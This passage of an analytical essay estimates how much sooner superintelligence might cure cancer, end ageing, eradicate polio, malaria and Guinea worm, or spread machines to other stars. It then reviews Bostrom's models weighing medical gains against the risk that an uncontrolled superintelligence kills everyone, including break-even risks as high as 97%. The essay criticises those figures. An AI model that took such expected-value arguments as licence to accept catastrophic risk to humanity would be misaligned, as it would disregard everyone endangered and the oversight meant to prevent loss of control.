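The history of protein design gives another reason to expect a long lag. *Will AI solve medicine?*, by Dattani and Trefethen, discusses a blog post in which the biologist Claus Wilke recalls that papers published between 2003 and 2009 made several problems in the field look solved. Researchers are still working on all of them, and for any particular protein, it may be that no method works well. Wilke thinks people tend to apply AI where data is plentiful and success is likely, so early results make a field look easier than it is. A superintelligence might cure a few of the easier cancers quickly and then take decades to cure the rest.

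### When human-led research might get there

Forecasters have given AGI a lot of attention, but there seems to be no comparable survey asking cancer researchers when they expect cures. The available dates for cures are mostly targets, extrapolations and individual opinions.

In 2022 the US government set a target of halving the cancer death rate within 25 years. To meet it, the rate would have to fall about 2.7% a year, nearly twice the recent pace. Amodei expects human science to eliminate most cancer this century, but on the current trend the death rate wouldn't fall by 90% until the 2170s. Lauterbach's range of 2045 to 2055 is much earlier, but he assumed help from AI.

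Human researchers sometimes cure a major disease suddenly. Dario Amodei's father died of hepatitis C only a few years before drugs such as sofosbuvir arrived, which cure about 95% of patients, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. The virus was an easier target than most cancers because its proteins differ from the patient's own. But a forecaster who extrapolated from the older, much less effective treatments would not have predicted the cure.

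### Three scenarios and three cancers

The table below compares three possible arrival dates with three targets. All of these dates are assumptions:

- Superintelligence arrives in 2030, 2040 or 2055.
- The lag is either 7 years, which is within Amodei's range, or 20 years, which allows for one full attempt at a drug that fails and a second that succeeds.
- Without superintelligence, people would eliminate cervical cancer in a rich country by 2040, as England intends to.
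- They would cure 90% of advanced melanoma by 2055, which would take another advance or two on the scale of checkpoint inhibitors.
- They would cure most solid tumours that have spread by 2090, which is roughly what Amodei's "this century" implies.

In each cell, the first result uses the 7-year lag and the second uses the 20-year lag. "SI" means that superintelligence gets there first.

| Target and assumed human date | Early (2030) | Middle (2040) | Late (2055) |
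|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer, 2040 | SI by 3 years / humans by 10 | Humans by 7 / humans by 20 | Humans by 22 / humans by 35 |
| Advanced melanoma, 2055 | SI by 18 / SI by 5 | SI by 8 / humans by 5 | Humans by 7 / humans by 20 |
| Metastatic solid tumours, 2090 | SI by 53 / SI by 40 | SI by 43 / SI by 30 | SI by 28 / SI by 15 |

Human researchers will probably eliminate cervical cancer before superintelligence could, because they already have the vaccine and mostly need to deliver it. The one case in which superintelligence wins, by three years, depends on it getting a new treatment to every woman who needs it within seven years. Elimination may come much later than 2040 in poorer countries, but mostly because of slow delivery, so a new discovery might not help much.

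Either superintelligence or human researchers could cure melanoma first, and moving the date for a human cure by ten years would change several of the results. For metastatic tumours, superintelligence reaches a cure first in every scenario. If it arrives in 2040, human researchers would be first only if it then took more than 50 years to find a cure.

Trials and slow-growing cells would delay human researchers too, so anyone who cites them to argue that cures would come long after superintelligence arrives should also expect human researchers to take a long time. If nobody has found a cure when superintelligence arrives, people working without it would still have to discover one and then test it. Superintelligence could hardly be slower than that, unless it caused a disaster or people refused to use it. So human researchers are most likely to reach a cure first where they already have the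 right treatment, or nearly have it, when superintelligence arrives.

Single dates hide how uncertain all of this is. If each term follows a bell curve and they are independent, then

chance that SI is first = Φ((H − A − L) / √(σ_A² + σ_L² + σ_H²)),

where A is the average arrival date, L the average lag and H the average human date. Each σ measures how uncertain that term is, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040, give or take 10 years, and the lag is 13 years, give or take 5. If the human dates are uncertain by 4 years for cervical cancer, 12 for melanoma and 30 for metastatic tumours, superintelligence has a 14% chance of being first with cervical cancer, 55% with melanoma and 88% with metastatic tumours. If there is also a 20% chance that nobody builds it this century, these fall to about 11%, 44% and 70%.

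The terms aren't really independent, though. Rapid progress in AI would bring superintelligence closer, but it would also give human researchers better tools.

### Why the two sides are hard to separate

Cancer researchers already depend on AI. Lauterbach told WDR's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2024) that they could hardly analyse their largest datasets without it. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) describes a new generation of drugs that came from searching huge datasets rather than from a scientist's hypothesis, and expects AI to run experiments in fully automated laboratories. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly thinks Amodei's timeline is unlikely, but his company gives its employees access to Claude, according to CBS News. If Lilly cured a cancer in 2034 with help from a much better Claude, both sides could claim to have been right.

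A forecast of when human researchers would reach cures describes a world that probably won't exist if it leaves out future AI. Forecasts that include future AI, such as Lauterbach's, already count part of what superintelligence is supposed to add.

AI also improves gradually, so there may be no clear arrival date. Suppose a cure needs 60 more years of research at today's pace, and AI smoothly raises that pace from its present level to ten times as fast between 2026 and 2041. The amount of research done by 2041 would be

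15 × (10 − 1) / ln 10 ≈ 59 years' worth.

Researchers would finish the cure about two months later. If AI instead made no difference until 2041 and then made research ten times as fast, the cure would arrive in 2045. In the gradual case, nearly all the work would be complete before AI reached its full speed, and most of it would have come from systems that were less than superintelligent.

Investment in AI can also speed up or delay human research. AI companies can help pay for biology, as Anthropic does with its laboratory in San Francisco, and cutting investment in AI could slow the development of tools that human researchers use. But if investors put money into superintelligence that would otherwise have gone to cancer research, human researchers will take longer to find cures. Suppose this delays their melanoma cure from 2055 to 2062. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 and the 20-year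 lag holds, it would produce the cure first, in 2060, but patients would wait five years longer than if nobody had tried to build it.

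## Ending ageing, eradicating infections and settling space

Cancer research needs both new ideas and long trials. Some other goals people set for superintelligence need very few new ideas or very few long trials, so they help show what extra intelligence could do by itself.

### Smallpox and polio

People have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, and they did it with a type of vaccine that dates from 1796. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. New ideas helped, including freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and the practice of tracing each case and vaccinating the people nearby instead of everyone. But for most of the 181 years between the first vaccine and the last natural case, a working vaccine existed and didn't reach everyone who needed it.

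Smallpox was also an easy target. It infected only humans, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one dose protected people for years.

Polio is harder to eradicate because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread through a city before anyone notices. Children also need several doses of vaccine. A global campaign has been running since 1988, and Pakistan's cases have fallen from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s to 12 in 2026 as of 4 December, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026).

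The last few cases of polio have been very hard to prevent. Wild polio caused 99 cases worldwide in 2024, according to EMPHNET's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio* (2026), and 52 in 2025. Pakistan's total has fallen since then, but Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reported 42 cases in Afghanistan by late October, twice as many as in all of 2025. Together, the two countries have already passed the 2025 total. The world will almost certainly miss the target of stopping wild transmission in 2026, given in WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It also missed the previous deadline, the end of 2023, according to the Independent Monitoring Board's *24th IMB Report* (2025).

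Polio persists in Pakistan and Afghanistan even though a vaccine exists. In north-western Pakistan, security restrictions keep vaccinators away from some children, while militants and some clerics claim that the vaccine causes infertility. In three days of November 2026, gunmen kidnapped five polio workers and killed two police officers on their way to guard a vaccination team, according to IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026). Afghan officials blame the surge in their country on the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan.

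A simple formula shows how little a better vaccine would help. To stop an infection from spreading, health workers need to reach

share to vaccinate = (1 − 1/R) / E,

where R is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and E is the share of vaccinated people who are protected. Suppose R is 6 and E is 95%. Health workers then have to vaccinate 88% of people. With a perfect vaccine they would still have to vaccinate 83%, which is impossible in a district where they can't reach a third of the children.

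Better science would help more with polio caused by the oral vaccine. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread where few children are immune and gradually regain its ability to paralyse. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026), the bulletin of the global eradication campaign, reports 64 such cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026 by 7 October, up from seven in 2025, compared with only 40 wild cases worldwide in 2026 by the same date. Scientists have already redesigned one version of the vaccine to make the virus less likely to regain that ability, and a superintelligence might design one in which it never could.

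Superintelligence might also find a way around the delivery problem, perhaps with a skin patch that parents could apply themselves. The monitoring board would welcome new ideas. After 37 years and $22 billion, it thinks traditional methods are bringing diminishing returns, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports. But a patch would only help if it reached families and parents trusted it. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) lists funding gaps among the main risks to eradication.

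### Guinea worm and malaria

Guinea worm disease has nearly disappeared without any vaccine or drug. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin. Health workers have taught villagers to filter their water and to keep anyone with an emerging worm out of ponds. Cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024.

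Infections in animals, especially dogs in Chad, are now the main complication in eradicating Guinea worm. Conflict makes it harder to find the remaining cases there and in neighbouring countries. A cheap test that detected infection before the worm emerged would help a lot by showing owners which dogs to keep away from water. A superintelligence might invent such a test, but people would still have to carry it out on the dogs.

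Existing tools probably aren't enough to eradicate malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa. Mosquitoes have evolved resistance to common insecticides, and in some places the parasite has evolved resistance to the best drugs. Two vaccines are now in use. The newer one, R21, reduced cases by about 75% over a year in places where malaria is seasonal, but protection fades and children need a booster.

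The most radical new tool is a gene drive, a genetic change that mosquitoes pass to nearly all their offspring instead of half. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used one that makes females infertile to wipe out caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations. More intelligence could help researchers make gene drives safer and predict their effects on other species, but they would still need governments' permission to use them. In August 2025, Burkina Faso ordered the research group Target Malaria to stop work there shortly after the group released modified mosquitoes, even though these didn't carry a gene drive.

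Superintelligence would probably help more with malaria than with polio or Guinea worm, but existing bed nets and drugs could save many of the people who now die of malaria.

### Why curing diseases adds so few years

After early adulthood, the risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years (Gompertz's law). If a treatment cuts the death rate at every age to a fraction k of what it was, people therefore gain about

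years of life gained = 8 × log₂(1/k).

If cancer causes a fifth of deaths at every age, curing all of it would add only about 2.6 years to life expectancy, because most of the people saved would soon die of something else. Preventing 90% of deaths from every cause would add about 27 years.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei suggests that AI might double the human lifespan to about 150. If people kept ageing at the same rate, adding 70 years to a lifespan of 80 would mean cutting the death rate at every age about 430-fold. Curing one disease after another would hardly achieve that, so medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing itself. Amodei notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but much of that rise came from fewer children dying, a gain rich countries can't repeat.

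### Testing a treatment for ageing

A treatment that slows ageing would have little effect on death rates at first. Suppose a drug makes 70-year-olds age 20% more slowly. After five years, their death rate would be only 8% lower than that of people on a placebo, and after ten years 16% lower. If 2% of untreated people die in the first year, a trial with 4,000 participants would need about 14 years to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. A trial in younger people would take longer, because fewer of them die.

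A treatment that made people biologically eight years younger would halve their death rate at once, and a trial of the same size could detect this in about 13 months. Radical treatments would therefore be easier to test than modest ones, which supports Amodei's general view of trials. But it would take another 50 years to find out whether the participants could live to 120, and a harmful side effect might take decades to appear.

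Researchers can test many ageing treatments on mice, which live for only two or three years, but mice age differently from people. Monkeys are a better guide, but they live for decades, so tests on them take much longer. Transformer quotes Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit as saying that biomedicine will be limited partly by "our ability to go out and gather the most useful observations".

Researchers hope to use surrogate endpoints instead. The best known are ageing clocks, which estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA. In a trial called CALERIE, about 220 healthy adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories by 25% for two years. The dieters managed a cut of about 12%. By one clock, they aged 2–3% more slowly, but two other clocks showed no clear effect. Nobody knows which clock is right, because no trial has yet shown that a treatment which slows a clock also makes people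 live longer.

### The evidence in people so far

No drug has been shown to slow ageing in humans. Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent organ transplant rejection, made mice live about 9–14% longer even when treatment began late in life. A 48-week trial in just over 100 people found no significant effect on its main measure, abdominal fat, but it was far too small and short to show whether the drug affects lifespan.

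At least one larger test could be run without superintelligence but is held up by a lack of money. Researchers have planned for about a decade to give 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 either a placebo or metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, and to count new diseases and deaths over about six years. Metformin's patent expired long ago, so no company would profit from a good result, and the organisers have spent years looking for funding.

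The most exciting idea is partial cell reprogramming. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi found that four genes could turn an adult mouse cell into something like an embryonic stem cell. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its identity and can form tumours, so researchers try to remove signs of age while keeping a skin cell a skin cell, either by switching the genes on briefly or by using only some of them.

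In 2020, David Sinclair's group at Harvard used three of the genes to restore some vision in mice with damaged optic nerves. In a later study by the company Rejuvenate Bio, very old mice given the same three genes lived about 18 more weeks, compared with nine for untreated mice. In early 2026 the FDA allowed Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, to begin the first human trial, in people with diseases of the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety, and even an improvement in patients' vision won't show that the method can rejuvenate a whole body.

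Reprogramming also illustrates how more intelligence could help. Human cells have about 1,600 genes whose main job is to control other genes, and there are about 270 billion ways to choose four of them. No laboratory could test them all, so a researcher who could predict the best combinations would have a large advantage. Cells in a dish also respond within days or weeks, so researchers can make many rounds of improvements before the slow trials begin.

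### What researchers expect without superintelligence

In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in some of the world's longest-lived populations. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men in these populations will live to 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself. In 2021, Michael Pearce and Adrian Raftery used records of extremely old people to forecast the longest human lifespan this century. They were nearly certain that someone would break the record of 122, but put the chance of someone reaching 130 at 13%.

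Both forecasts rely on past trends, so they can't say much about a treatment unlike any that exists. The biologist Aubrey de Grey, who does expect such treatments, has given about even odds that by the late 2030s medicine will be extending lives faster than people age. His view is far from the mainstream. If researchers like Olshansky are right, human-led research will be too late to extend the lives of most people alive today by much, which makes ageing one of the best candidates for a goal that needs superintelligence. (Bostrom's argument about when to build it depends partly on this.)

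### A settlement in the solar system

A permanent settlement on Mars or the Moon would need far more than rockets. Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began as enthusiasts for space settlement, but in their book *A City on Mars* (2023) they conclude that nobody is close to ready for it.

The first difficulty is radiation. Based on measurements from the spacecraft that carried the Curiosity rover, astronauts would receive about 0.66 sieverts on a return trip to Mars, slightly more than NASA allows in a whole career. Settlers could shelter under several metres of soil, but they would then spend most of their lives indoors.

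Settlers would also have to raise children. No mammal has gone through conception, pregnancy and birth in space, and nobody knows whether a child could grow up healthy in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. Long stays in orbit weaken adults' bones and muscles, but there is almost no evidence about the effects of partial gravity, because people have spent only a few days on the Moon.

A settlement must also recycle its air, water and food. In the early 1990s, eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in Arizona. They were often hungry, and oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%. The managers had to pump more in, but a settlement on Mars would have to wait months for such help.

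Finally, a settlement would cost an enormous amount and has no obvious way to earn money. The Weinersmiths doubt the usual reply that it would protect humanity from disaster, because Earth after a nuclear war or severe climate change would still be easier to live on than Mars. They also worry that countries would fight over the best sites, since space law is vague about who may use them. They advise doing decades of research first and then founding a large settlement rather than a small, fragile one.

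A superintelligence could help most with life support and with robots that build shelters before anyone arrives. It couldn't learn in a month how Martian gravity affects a ten-year-old, but it might avoid the question by building a rotating space station in which people feel normal gravity. That idea is decades old, so people mainly lack a cheap way to build in space.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's design

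Sending machines to other stars avoids most of the problems of keeping people alive. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed a way to reach other galaxies. They wanted to show that aliens could have reached us from millions of galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and automate any task.

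The design starts with a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg choose a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and mechanical arms. They think this is reasonable because an acorn, which weighs a gram or more, can build an oak tree. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a more conservative 1980 design that would need 500 years to copy itself.

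The next step is to take Mercury apart and use its material to collect solar energy. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They turn a third of the sunlight into useful energy and use a tenth of that energy to throw material into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material becomes mirrors and other solar collectors, which take five years to make and put in place. The collectors send energy back to Mercury so that the machines can mine faster.

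On these figures, the first square kilometre of collectors lifts about a million tonnes a year, enough for roughly 135 square kilometres of new collectors at the 3.9 kilograms per square metre that Armstrong and Sandberg assume. At this rate of growth, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The collectors then form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of satellites around the Sun that captures much of its light.

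The swarm powers coilguns, which use magnets to accelerate the probes. Each probe then coasts for millions or billions of years and needs a rocket only to slow down. The mass it must carry follows from

change in speed = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)],

where c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg compare three rockets:

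| Rocket | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches | Same, with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of c | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% of c | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% of c | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title is the figure for fusion if all of the swarm's power goes to the launches. On arrival, each replicator would build a new swarm and send probes to the stars of its galaxy. Probes from Earth could spread through the Milky Way in the same way, at lower speeds.

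Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. With a fission rocket, stopping from 80% of the speed of light instead of 50% would raise the launch mass from 31 tonnes to 32 million tonnes. They calculate that at 99% of the speed of light, about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they allow 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust, so ten times as much dust would raise the 31 to about 700 trillion.

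Another weak point of the Mercury stage is that the machines have to make every part of themselves from local material. Bringing even 1% of the collectors' mass from Earth would mean launching more than a billion billion tonnes. People already build solar panels and mine metals, but nobody has built a factory that can copy itself completely.

### Which steps need superhuman intelligence

Two of these steps require autonomous machines. People couldn't supervise billions of mining machines on Mercury one by one, and they couldn't supervise a probe in another galaxy at all, because a question would take millions of years to reach Earth. The probe's AI would have to deal with an unfamiliar asteroid by itself, which might require human-level judgement, but nothing in the design clearly requires more. The Dyson swarm and the coilguns need a huge amount of construction but no ideas beyond human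 understanding.

Superhuman intelligence would mainly make space settlement happen sooner. Armstrong and Sandberg expect people to have self-replicating machines and AI within "the next few millennia", and say the project could start within decades. A superintelligence might design the 30-gram replicator in years instead of centuries. This is probably the step where it would help most, because nobody today knows how to build such a machine, and the launches would take centuries or millennia instead of hours if the replicator weighed 500 tonnes.

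The replicators would carry no passengers. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that if a computer could run a human mind, one gram of diamond could store the population of Britain. Anyone who thinks a copied mind isn't a person would need another way to get people there, such as having the replicator grow them from stored genetic information. The design shows that machines could probably spread between stars, which is much easier than settling people there.

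### A century in a decade

Amodei's compressed century covers biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, make a similar argument for technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The total thinking AI can do is growing more than twentyfold each year, according to Forethought's summary of the paper. Even at half the current rate of improvement, it could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade.

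The formula speed-up = N^λ allows for diminishing returns from extra researchers. Even if λ is only 1/6, a millionfold increase in research makes progress ten times as fast, so the claim can sound extreme and still rest on fairly cautious assumptions about thinking. According to the post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the conclusion doesn't depend on AI improving itself and would hold even if developers soon stopped adding computing power.

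The argument depends on AI first being able to replace human researchers to a meaningful extent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some things to speed up more than others. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a project's time can't be shortened, the project can never go more than ten times as fast.

They also describe an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots rapidly build more factories and robots. This would speed up the construction of a Dyson swarm, where the slow steps are mostly mining and manufacturing. It would do much less to shorten a 14-year trial of an ageing drug, or to raise vaccination rates in a district where parents don't trust the vaccine. A decade of superintelligence could therefore bring far more than a century's progress in space engineering, but much less than a century's progress in public health.

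The last column of the table below is a judgement about how much sooner superintelligence would reach each goal, assuming people stay in control of it.

| Goal | Main limiting factors | Likely gain from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Eradicating polio | Conflict, trust, reaching children | Small; safer vaccines that are easier to give |
| Eradicating Guinea worm | Infected animals, finding the last cases | Small; an early test would help |
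| Eradicating malaria | Resistance, money, delivery, permission for new tools | Moderate to large |
| Curing the hardest cancers | Poor disease models, missing ideas, trials | Large, but trials limit the speed |
| Slowing ageing | Long trials, unproven surrogate endpoints | Large for finding drugs, smaller for proving that they work |
| Reversing ageing | No proven method, long-term safety | Potentially very large |
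| Settling the solar system | Cost, life support, unknown effects on children | Large for engineering, small for learning how children develop |
| Sending machines to other stars | Self-replicating machines, energy, construction | Very large; could save centuries |

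## Whether the prospect of cures justifies building superintelligence soon

Estimates so far of the gains from superintelligence assume that people stay in control of it. Many researchers think people might lose control, and that a superintelligence could then kill everyone. So even someone who expects it to find cures decades before human researchers would has to decide how much risk those cures are worth, and whether waiting would reduce the risk.

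### A risky operation

Bostrom compares developing AI to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill him. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which people who want to stop AI development sometimes use, because a roulette player can stay safe by putting down the gun. Like the patient, people are already in danger, and about 170,000 die every day.

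Bostrom's paper takes the person-affecting view, which counts only existing people. In its simplest model, people either launch superintelligence today or never do, and a launch either succeeds or kills everyone at once. Launching raises people's expected years of life, weighted by quality, if

risk of catastrophe < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year without superintelligence, and m₁ is the chance after a successful launch. Quality of life is q₀ without superintelligence and q₁ with it. If the chance of dying stays the same every year, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance.

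Bostrom gets his figure of 40 remaining years from a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. This makes m₀ 1/40. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years, so m₁ is 1/1,400. If quality of life stays the same and x is the risk of catastrophe, launching is better when

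(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

In other words, launching would raise average life expectancy even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 67%.

The 97% therefore depends on ending ageing. Curing all cancer would add only about 2.6 years, so someone who wanted superintelligence only for a cancer cure should, by this rule, refuse any launch with more than a 6% chance of killing everyone (1 − 40/42.6). This limit assumes human researchers would never find the cures themselves, and it would be lower if they did.

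### How long to wait

Instead of choosing between now and never, people could wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The best time to wait is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r measures how fast the risk falls. (A fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.) If the answer is negative, people should launch immediately.

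The formula weighs the safety gained by waiting against the deaths that occur before launch, which in this model are 2.5% of people each year. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk by five percentage points. But the 2.5% of people who die that year miss a 50% chance of being saved, a loss equivalent to about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better, and it stays better until the risk is much lower.

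The table gives some of Bostrom's results:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(The paper also gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but its own formula gives about 31.)

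In the model, the longest delays come when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. Even the longest delays end before superintelligence is safe. If the risk that everyone dies falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years. By the model's standard, the wait is worthwhile because it raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

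Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, so he counts extra years for less as life gets longer. He also discounts the future by 3% a year and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. These changes partly cancel out. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay drops from 9.4 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch is 21%.

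A later version assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can finally test the system itself. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, then more slowly. The best pause between building AGI and deploying it widely then usually lasts from a few months to a few years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases he would even speed up development, to sooner reach the months when safety research is most productive.

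This advice relies heavily on safety research speeding up when he expects it to. It also requires that the system can't cause a catastrophe while researchers are studying it, which may be hard to guarantee if it is smarter than they are.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse. It might come too early, move development to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, so if the right pause is more than a year, competitors would have to agree to it.

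### What better medicine would change

In the model, human medical progress lowers m₀. If people lived longer without superintelligence, they would have more to lose from a failed launch and less to gain from a successful one. The next table still assumes that success gives people 1,400 years of life, and it assumes equal quality of life. The last two columns apply the timing formula to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

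| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Risk at which to launch if people can wait | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
| 80 | 94% | 10% | 15 years |
| 700 | 50% | 0.7% | 41 years |
| 1,400 | 0% | – | Never launch |

Doubling people's remaining years to 80 hardly changes the now-or-never threshold, because 80 years is still very short compared with 1,400. Curing all cancer would lower the threshold by about 0.2 percentage points. A critic of AI therefore can't rebut the simplest model by pointing to normal medical progress.

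But medical progress matters much more when people can delay the launch. Doubling their remaining years halves the share who die each year while waiting for a safer system. The best delay then rises from nine years to 15, which roughly halves the risk at launch. Better human-led medicine would therefore strengthen the case for waiting, even if it were still far from making superintelligence unnecessary.

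Bostrom also tests this in the version where safety research speeds up. The table below shows one of his scenarios, in which AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The delays start once AGI exists.

| Death rate once AGI exists | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
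| Falls to 1/1,400 a year | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years | 13.6 years |
| Same fall, future discounted by 1.5% instead of 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 22.2 years | 29.4 years |
| Doubles | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

In this version, people eventually launch superintelligence even after medicine has ended ageing, because the version assumes that superintelligence would make life twice as good. Under the original rule, that improvement alone would justify a risk of up to 50%. Anyone who doubts that life would improve that much should wait longer.

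People could decide to delay superintelligence before anti-aging treatments exist, if they expect them soon. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then put off superintelligence for 50 years, and their risk of dying during that time would be lower than the risk over ten years at today's death rates.

He doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because trials and delivery take time. Treatments invented by a superintelligence would also take time to test and deliver, but in his model death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. If the treatments took 20 years to arrive, the threshold in his simplest rule would fall only from 97% to about 95%.

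A more serious gap is that Bostrom never estimates the likelihood that people could live much longer without superintelligence. One reader complained that he models safety research in great detail but treats this possibility as a side case, even though he admits it could change the best date considerably. Bostrom gave no number when he replied to such criticism. He said that progress on longevity has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early.

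Even a small chance that human-led medicine will greatly extend life would matter. If it gives people now alive a 10% chance of living another 700 years and a 90% chance of living another 40, their expected remaining life is 106 years instead of 40. The now-or-never threshold falls only to 92%, but people have a new reason to wait, because they could find out whether the treatments work before gambling on superintelligence.

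### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. A one-year delay would lead to that many additional deaths only if superintelligence could prevent every death. If it cured only cancer, the delay would lead to just under 10 million deaths, minus those that human medicine would have prevented anyway.

Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so each percentage point of risk equals 82 million expected deaths. By a simple count of existing lives, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only cancer deaths, a reduction of 0.12 points is enough.

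The timing model also conflicts with these real death rates. Its constant death rate of 2.5% would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The average person does have about 40 years left, as that rate implies, but most people are young and very unlikely to die soon, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With today's real death rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to build superintelligence under the model would be when the risk had fallen to about 6%, instead of 19%. That threshold would rise again as the people now alive grew older, but not immediately.

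Delay also harms some people far more than others. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so for now she loses almost nothing by waiting. Someone with advanced pancreatic cancer may have only months to live. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch and the most to gain, so giving priority to the worst off favors launching sooner. If most of the value of life comes in the first 70 years or so, the opposite follows, because a failed launch takes far more from the young than from the old. Bostrom rejects that premise, arguing that old age might seem less valuable mainly because it currently brings illness and loneliness.

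### Killing most people to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also represent the share of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, compared with 40 without the launch, so the launch would be justified under the simplest model.

A critic who pointed this out called such a deal horrible. Bostrom replied that the simplest model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, that the later models take more into account, and that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. But the critic's point also applies to the basic timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under that model is when the risk reaches 32%, and killing 32% of people for certain would be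 just as acceptable.

A higher average life expectancy isn't enough to justify launching a superintelligence. Most people would refuse to kill a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest, and a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is arguably worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild. Some risk may still be worth taking, since patients reasonably accept dangerous operations.

### Future generations

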